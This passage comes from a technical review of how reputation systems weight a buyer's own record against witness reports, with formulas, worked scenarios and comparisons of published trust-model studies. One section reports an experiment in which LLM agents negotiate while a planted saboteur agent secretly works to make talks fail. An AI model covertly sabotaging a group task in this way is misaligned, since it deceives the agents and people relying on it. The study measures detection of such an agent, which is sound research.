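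*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) extends the framework by adding a third kind of experience, in which the way some people treat a player affects how that player treats others. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to a wider range of conflicts between individual and group interests.

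### Leaving the decision to a language model

A designer could supply a language model with a trust score and let the model decide how much weight to give it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* tested this in series of 20 negotiations. In each negotiation, five AI agents had to settle five issues, such as budget and location, with four options for each. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail, but a deal needed only four votes, and the other four agents could always have reached one that suited them all.

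Between negotiations, the agents kept only a score for each counterpart, without transcripts. The scores came from the Beta formula, a fixed set of five measures, or criteria that the model chose itself. By the fifth negotiation of the main experiment, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments.

Accurate scores did not reliably lead to more deals. The table shows how often agents reached a deal in a second experiment, in which one of the honest agents was a hard bargainer that held out for more than its minimum. The informative scores come from the Beta formula, and each figure covers 200 negotiations.

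| Information given to the agents | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Scores without advice on using them | 35.5% | 45.0% |
| Scores with advice | 68.5% | 46.0% |
| Every score fixed at 0.5, with advice | 49.0% | 31.0% |
| Random scores, with advice | 55.5% | 33.5% |

Grok's improvement came mostly from the advice, which worked best when the scores were informative. When the researchers gave agents with advice the scores that agents had formed without it, the rate was 66.0%, so better scores explain little of the improvement. Gemini gained almost nothing from the advice. In the main experiment, with two hard bargainers, the same scores and advice raised Grok's rate only from 41.5% to 50.5%, and no form of trust score significantly changed Gemini's. Both models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may use such scores better.

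The agents' private reasoning helps explain the failures. With scores, Grok discussed the proposer's credibility in at least 91% of its votes, compared with about 2% without them. Agents also designed more proposals to pass without the saboteur's vote. But many negotiations failed because a hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected a deal that was good enough for every honest agent. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but recognized in only 0.8% of these cases that its own vote would decide the outcome.

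Agents that chose their own criteria also weighted them, and about 30% of the weight moved to different criteria from one negotiation to the next. This may have been a sensible response to new evidence, but it would make the scores hard to audit. The Beta formula led to similar results, with no significant difference from the other two methods in 15 of 16 comparisons of deals and their value. A designer therefore seems to lose little by leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code, and should put more effort into telling the model how to use the score. The agents received no witness reports, so the study doesn't show what α a language model would choose.

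### Explaining which weight decided the choice

Whoever sets the weights, the user may want to know whether they affected the result. *Explaining reputation assessments* proposes swapping the weights and checking whether two providers change order. In its example, the user's own experience rates provider B at 0.55 for punctuality and provider E at 0.20, while witnesses rate them at 0.70 and 1.00. With a weight of 0.75 on experience and 0.25 on witness reports, B scores 0.59 and E scores 0.40. With the weights swapped, B scores 0.66 and E scores 0.80. The system then explains that witnesses prefer E, but that the user's own experience favours B and counts for more.

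The 30 students judged rankings of delivery firms using either such explanations or a table of scores, and judged them again after learning how good the firms really were. The explanations contained less information than the tables, but the students' two judgements differed by about the same amount with either format. Most students accepted whatever ranking they saw. Explanations of TRAVOS more often helped students recognize a ranking they would later reject, but still in only 35% of such cases. The paper suggests that this was because TRAVOS calculates its weights, so the explanations revealed weights the students had not chosen themselves, but the study did not test this separately. Students found the tables clearer and more trustworthy than the text.

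The swap test can miss a ranking's sensitivity to the weights when they are nearly equal. At an α of 0.5, swapping changes nothing, so the system would not mention the weights. Yet an α of 0.45 would put E ahead of B. Reporting the break-even weight would avoid this problem. B is the better choice whenever the user's own experience counts for more than 46%. With k at 16 and equally long records for both providers, the user would reach that weight after about 14 dealings with each.

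## How far results depend on the schedule

A different weighting schedule can change a counterparty's score, the decision an agent bases on that score, and how well the agent does as a result. But many changes in the score don't affect the decision, and some changed decisions are improvements.

### When the score changes

The blend R = αI + (1 − α)S is a straight line in α, so

change in R = change in α × (I − S)

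The schedule therefore matters only where the buyer's own record and the reports disagree. The buyer in the opening example has an I of 0.80 and an S of 0.79, so moving α from 0 to 1 changes R by 0.01.

The usual gap between direct experience and reputation depends on how accurate each is. If their errors are independent, the average squared gap is m + σ²/n, where m is the witnesses' mean squared error, σ² is the variance of a single outcome and n is the number of direct dealings. The square root of this average gives the typical gap. For a seller that succeeds 80% of the time and witnesses that are typically wrong by 0.1, it is 0.41 after one dealing, 0.20 after five, 0.13 after 20 and 0.11 after 100.

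The typical difference between two schedules' scores is the typical gap between the direct and reputation scores multiplied by the difference in α. The difference between the linear schedule with a step of 0.01 and the best weight, n/(n + 16), peaks at about 0.05 after 16 dealings and falls to 0.015 after 100. If the witnesses are typically wrong by 0.3, the best weight rises much faster, and the difference peaks at about 0.24 after eight dealings.

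In Gaur and Sharma's model, the gap is often smaller than the evidence warrants because *I* already includes earlier reports. A designer who tried several steps on their Scenario 1 could easily conclude that the step does not matter.

### When the decision changes

Suppose the buyer accepts a seller whose R is at least T. If I and S are both above T, or both below it, every α leads to the same decision. If T lies between them, the decision switches at

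break-even α = (S − T)/(S − I)

Scenario 2 in the 2011 paper is a case of this kind. A buyer has made 45 purchases from a seller whose overall reputation stands at 0.51, just above the buyer's threshold of 0.5 for a reputed seller. The next purchase costs 6,750, and the goods turn out to be worth about 7% less than the buyer expected. With a penalty factor of 3, the seller's individual reputation falls:

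ξ = 3 × 0.06496/1.045 = 0.1865

I = 0.51 − 0.1865 × 0.49 = 0.4186

The witnesses still rate the seller at 0.54. With a step of 0.01, α is 0.45 and

R = 0.45 × 0.4186 + 0.55 × 0.54 = 0.485

The seller is now below the threshold and loses its reputed status. With a step of 0.005, α would be 0.225, R would be 0.513, and the seller would keep its status. R equals the threshold when α is 0.04/0.1214, or about 0.33, which corresponds to a step of about 0.0073.

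This buyer had only two reputed sellers before the demotion. It buys from a non-reputed seller only when no reputed seller makes an offer or, occasionally, when it tries out a newcomer. Because it recalculates R only after a purchase, the demoted seller may wait a long time for a chance to recover.

The result also depends on the threshold and the penalty factor. With Scenario 1's threshold of 0.45, the seller would keep its status at any step up to 0.0165. Scenario 3's threshold of 0.4 is below both I and S, so no step could remove the seller. With the penalty factor of 2 that Gaur and Sharma use in their tables, R would be 0.499, and the seller would just miss the threshold of 0.5.

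The figure of 0.0073 is also based on a fixed earlier score of 0.51, but a smaller step would have kept that score closer to the witnesses' opinion throughout the previous 45 purchases. If the witnesses had always said 0.54, the seller would probably have started this purchase with a higher score. A starting score of 0.537 would have been enough for it to keep its status even at a step of 0.01.

Scenario 2 shows that a decision can depend on the step, but not how often this happens. A rough estimate can be made for the same 80% seller, assuming a threshold of 0.75, 20 past dealings, and witnesses whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The linear schedule sets α to 0.20, while the best value is 0.56, and the two weights lead to different decisions in about 16% of cases.

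The seller should be accepted, since its true rate is above the threshold. The linear schedule wrongly rejects it 27% of the time, and the best weight 22% of the time. In 10% of cases only the linear schedule rejects the seller, and in 6% only the best weight does. Counting all these disagreements would overstate the effect of the schedule about three times, because in more than a third of them the linear schedule is right by luck.

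Most of these reversals involve borderline sellers, and mistakes about them tend to do little harm. A buyer that needs a success rate of 75% loses little by accepting a seller at 74%. Mistakes about sellers far from the threshold do more harm, but they can occur only if the schedule gives a lot of weight to a very inaccurate source.

### What a wrong weight costs

The expected squared error of R, from the derivation of the best weight, is α²σ²/n + (1 − α)²m. Expanding it gives

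(σ²/n + m)α² − 2mα + m

This is a parabola with its lowest point at the best weight, α* = m/(m + σ²/n). Completing the square shows how much error any other weight adds:

extra squared error = (α − α*)²(σ²/n + m)

Dividing by the smallest possible error gives the relative loss, in the form Mahler uses:

relative loss = (α − α*)²/[α*(1 − α*)]

Small misjudgements of the weight add little to the squared error, because the difference in weights is squared. If the best weight is 0.5, using 0.4 raises the squared error by 4%, and using 0.3 raises it by 16%. The same misjudgement raises the error by a larger percentage when one source is much better than the other. If the best weight is 0.9, using 0.8 raises the squared error by 11%.

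The linear schedule with a step of 0.01 often misses by more than that. For the 80% seller and witnesses wrong by 0.1, the best weight on direct experience after 16 dealings is 0.50, but the schedule gives 0.16. This raises the squared error to 46% above the minimum and the typical error from 0.071 to 0.085. With witnesses wrong by 0.3, the best weight after five dealings is 0.74, but the schedule gives 0.05. The squared error is then about 3.4 times the minimum, and the typical error is 0.29 instead of 0.15.

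Schedules of the form n/(n + k) are less sensitive to a wrong parameter. Mahler's general result is that if k is wrong by a factor of T (here a ratio, not the threshold), the squared error rises by at most (T − 1)²/(4T). A factor of four therefore raises it by at most 56%, and a factor of ten at most roughly triples it.

### Three schedules compared

The next two tables compare three schedules that do not adapt to the witnesses. The first is the linear schedule with a step of 0.01. The second raises α as n/13 until it reaches 1, using the threshold of 13 dealings from Zhang and Cohen's experiments. The third is the shrinkage schedule n/(n + 16). Yu describes an earlier design with the same aim as the second, by Mui and Mohtashemi in 2002, in which an agent relies entirely on reports at first and tries to gather enough direct evidence to do without them.

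| Past dealings | α, linear | α, threshold | α, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |

The second table gives the typical error of R for the 80% seller. "Good" witnesses are typically wrong by 0.1 and "bad" ones by 0.3. The shrinkage schedule is the best possible with good witnesses because its constant was chosen for them, so its error with bad witnesses is the fairer test.

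| Past dealings | Linear, good | Threshold, good | Shrinkage, good | Linear, bad | Threshold, bad | Shrinkage, bad | Best weight, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.082 | 0.089 | 0.067 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
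| 100 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The choice of schedule hardly matters when witnesses are good, since the largest difference between any two schedules is 0.022, after 20 dealings. But when witnesses are bad, the linear schedule's typical error after 20 dealings is nearly three times that of the threshold schedule. The threshold schedule is the best of the three at that point, although it is the worst when witnesses are good.

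A buyer that is unsure of its witnesses should rely on their reports at first but shift to its own record fairly soon. After one dealing, its own record has a typical error of 0.40, which is worse than that of even the bad witnesses. After 20 dealings, a buyer that relies too much on its own record has a typical error of 0.09, however good or bad the witnesses are. A buyer that relies too much on reports has an error almost as large as that of the reports, and it may not know how large that is.

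The difference is clearer over a whole relationship. The next table shows the sum of the squared errors of R after each of the first 100 dealings, divided by the smallest possible sum for the same witnesses.

| Schedule | Good witnesses | Bad witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 3.2 | 14.8 |
| Linear, step of 0.005 | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| Linear, step of 0.01 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Threshold of 13 dealings | 1.4 | 1.2 |
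| n/(n + 16) | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| n/(n + 5) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Own record only | 2.7 | 1.4 |

How quickly a schedule shifts weight to direct experience matters more here than the shape of its curve. The threshold schedule is also a straight line, but it reaches equal weight after six or seven dealings instead of 50 and performs much more like n/(n + 5) than like the slower lines. Zhang and Cohen's standard of evidence looked too loose to guarantee accuracy, but a threshold of 13 works well when the buyer does not know how good its witnesses are.

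The ideal k is 16 for the good witnesses and 1.8 for the bad ones. Setting k to 5 makes the error about 20% higher than the ideal k would for either group. A designer who knows only that the witnesses' typical error is between 0.1 and 0.3 can therefore still choose a reasonable schedule. The step of 0.01 would suit only witnesses more accurate than either group.

These figures are for a seller that never changes and a buyer that judges deliveries without bias. If the seller can change, schedules that end at an α of 1 perform worse than the later rows of the tables show.

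### What published studies varied

The 2011 paper and the 2016 paper by Sharma and colleagues, which proposed the linear schedule, do not include this analysis. Neither reports results for any step other than 0.01.

Sharma and colleagues' 2016 paper compares their model with two others that use only the buyer's own experience, equivalent to an α of 1. In one test they gave all three models the same basic penalty factor of 1.8 so that it would not affect the comparison. But the other two models also ignore the price of a purchase, and Sharma and colleagues attribute their model's advantage to this difference. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a rising α helped.

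Among other studies that varied parts of a trust model, the parameter search that Kiefhaber describes comes closest to testing the schedule, because it changed the confidence thresholds at which an agent stops using third-party reports. The settings mattered much less when reports were available than when they were not.

*Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025) reports a much larger search (Eric Yu, not the Yu cited above). It models organisations that cooperate and compete at the same time, and covers every combination of five values for each of seven parameters, 78,125 in all. Its reputation measure records the partner's past violations and involves no third parties, so the model has no counterpart to α.

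Across all the combinations Pant and Yu tested, a violation reduced trust a median of 3.0 times as fast as cooperation built it. But the typical rates they feed into the model are 0.30 for violations and 0.10 for cooperation, so the result largely repeats the inputs. They also present a median recovery of 111% after 35 periods of renewed cooperation as evidence of lasting damage. If that percentage compares trust with its level before the violation, trust ended up higher than it began, and testing many combinations does not make it a suitable measure of lasting damage.

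Comparisons of whole trust models usually keep each model's weights fixed. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compares FIRE with two versions of another model, CA, in a market of 100 providers and 500 consumers. It gives FIRE a coefficient of 2.0 for a consumer's own dealings and 1.0 for witness reports, as in the 2004 experiments, but lowers the coefficient for the owner's rules from 4.0 to 2.0. When all four of FIRE's sources are fully reliable, that reduction raises the weight on the consumer's own record from 27% to 36%. Two evaluations of FIRE can therefore test noticeably different schedules.

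*Distributed Online Life-Long Learning (DOL3) for Multi-agent Trust and Reputation Assessment* (2024) varies the environment instead. It compares its own model with older ones, including SPORAS and REGRET, in static and changing networks, with central or decentralised updating. If one model performs better, the cause could be its weights, its update rule or its way of handling newcomers.

### Five reputation designs in a data market

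Yamamoto and Hayashi (2025), in *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets*, compared five ways of turning buyers' reviews into a provider's score. Some discount old reviews, some give more weight to influential or trusted reviewers, and one uses the Beta formula. The simulation had 2,000 providers and 2,000 buyers of industrial data, ran for 120 months, and used agents that learned from their results. Each design was compared with a market that had no reputation system.

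The choice of design affected the market. PageRank, which gives more influence to better-connected reviewers, produced the highest total revenue but also the greatest inequality between providers. PeerTrust, which combines a review's age with the reviewer's credibility and the quality of the data, spread sales more evenly. Yamamoto and Hayashi then built a hybrid of PeerTrust and the Beta design, and prices followed quality more closely under the hybrid than under any of the five original designs.

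All these designs pool reviews from every buyer, and none blends the result with a buyer's own record, so α is effectively 0 throughout. They differ in how they calculate S. The closest thing to a weighting schedule is a confidence factor, n/(n + k), where n is the amount of evidence about a provider. The study uses only k = 2 in the Beta design and k = 4 in the hybrid.

It also doesn't show whether buyers benefited, because its measure of welfare adds up the revenue of the providers, the marketplace and the platform operator but omits what buyers gained from the data. The market without reputations did worst by that measure, yet the data sold in it had the highest average quality.

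Yamamoto and Hayashi acknowledge that they did not justify their parameter values or run sensitivity analyses. At least one setting looks important. A buyer's review equals 0.5 plus 0.8 times the buyer's utility, capped at 1, so any utility above 0.625 produces a review of 1. Leaving price aside, data of quality 0.75 from a provider with a reputation of 0.6 gives a utility of 0.64 under their general formula. Unless price lowers that figure, ordinary purchases receive perfect reviews, and the five designs have little information to tell providers apart.

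### How the choice of partner changes the result

Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues (2013), in *Decision making matters*, showed how much a comparison of trust models can depend on how the buyer chooses a partner, which is not part of the trust model. They tested five models in a simulated market of 100 agents, in which less capable agents were more likely to lie about others. The buyer either always dealt with the agent it trusted most or chose at random, with better odds for more trusted agents. They averaged the results over 30 runs of 500 interactions each.

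Accuracy is based on how many pairs of agents a model ranks in the right order, with 0.5 for a model with no information and 1 for a perfect one. Utility is the quality the buyer received as a share of the best available. The table gives the results for both measures, using the middle setting for models that need a cut-off between good and bad outcomes.

| Trust model | Accuracy, most trusted | Utility, most trusted | Accuracy, random | Utility, random |
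|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Singh and Sycara | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Abdul-Rahman and Hailes | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Beta Reputation System | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| TRAVOS | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| EigenTrust | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

EigenTrust ranked last by utility under the first rule and first under the second. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.2, where 1 means the same order. Under random choice the buyer met more agents, which made the Beta Reputation System much more accurate, but many of those agents were poor, so its utility fell. A schedule that makes the scores more accurate can therefore leave the buyer no better off, depending on how the buyer uses them.

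The cut-off for a good outcome mattered almost as much as the choice of model. When the buyer always chose the most trusted agent, raising TRAVOS's cut-off from 0.25 to 0.75 increased its utility from 0.65 to 0.96, even though its accuracy at the higher setting was only 0.54, barely better than guessing. This buyer only needed to find the best agents, which a strict cut-off identifies even though it cannot distinguish bad agents from mediocre ones.

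Jelenc and colleagues used recommended or sensible settings for each model and did not vary the balance between experience and opinions. Their selection rules would still affect any test of a schedule. With 500 interactions among 100 agents, the buyer deals with each agent five times on average. Under random choice, a linear schedule with a step of 0.01 would keep α close to 0 for most agents. Under the other rule, the buyer could deal with one favoured agent hundreds of times, so that α reached 1 for that agent and hardly changed for the other agents.

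### A study that would measure sensitivity

A proper test would start by giving every schedule the same dealings and the same reports. Otherwise, schedules that produce different results early on would lead the buyer to different sellers, and therefore to different evidence. Jelenc and colleagues' testbed has a mode that prevents this by choosing the buyer's partners. In this first stage, researchers would record the error of R after 1, 5, 20, 50 and 100 dealings with the same seller, because a single average over the run would not show when the schedule matters.

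In a second stage, the buyer would use each schedule to choose partners, and the researchers would measure the buyer's profit after subtracting the cost of asking for reports. In both stages, the researchers should keep the buyer's own record separate from the reports, so that α is the actual weight on experience.

The schedules themselves should differ in speed and shape independently. One way is to define speed as the number of dealings at which α reaches 0.5, and to test values of 2, 5, 16 and 50 for a straight line, a square-root curve and n/(n + k). With fixed weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 for comparison, that makes 15 schedules. The market should vary too:

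| Condition | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Typical error of honest witnesses | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Share of witnesses that collude | 0, 20%, 60% |
| Typical change in the seller per dealing | 0, 0.01, 0.04 |
| Threshold for accepting a seller | 0.6, 0.75, 0.9 |
| Choice of partner | Most trusted, random with better odds for the trusted |

This gives 216 markets and 3,240 combinations, far fewer than Pant and Yu ran. Running each combination 100 times at random makes 324,000 runs. A tool such as the testbed in *aTLAS a Testbed to Examine Trust for a Redecentralized Web*, which lets researchers run trust models under different scenarios and configurations, could be a starting point.

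Schedules should be tested on the same random events, because this makes small differences much easier to detect. In the earlier example, the linear schedule wrongly rejected the 80% seller 27% of the time, while the best weight did so 22% of the time. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 290 cases if both schedules are tested on the same ones, but about 680 per schedule if each is tested on its own random cases.

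Researchers should report how much of the variation in profit comes from the schedule's speed, how much from its shape, and how much from the threshold and the choice of partner. If the threshold matters far more than the schedule, designers should focus on the threshold. Researchers should also choose the best settings in one set of markets and test them in another set that includes markets where sellers know the schedule and wait for α to reach 1 before they cheat.

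The effect of α on the score depends directly on the gap between a buyer's own experience and witnesses' reports, and simulations cannot show how often real buyers and witnesses disagree. A marketplace could measure the gap from its own records by comparing each buyer's experience of a seller with the average rating from everyone else, grouped by the number of past dealings. If the gap is usually 0.02, even a large error in α will seldom change a decision, but a gap that is often 0.3 is a good reason to run the full study.
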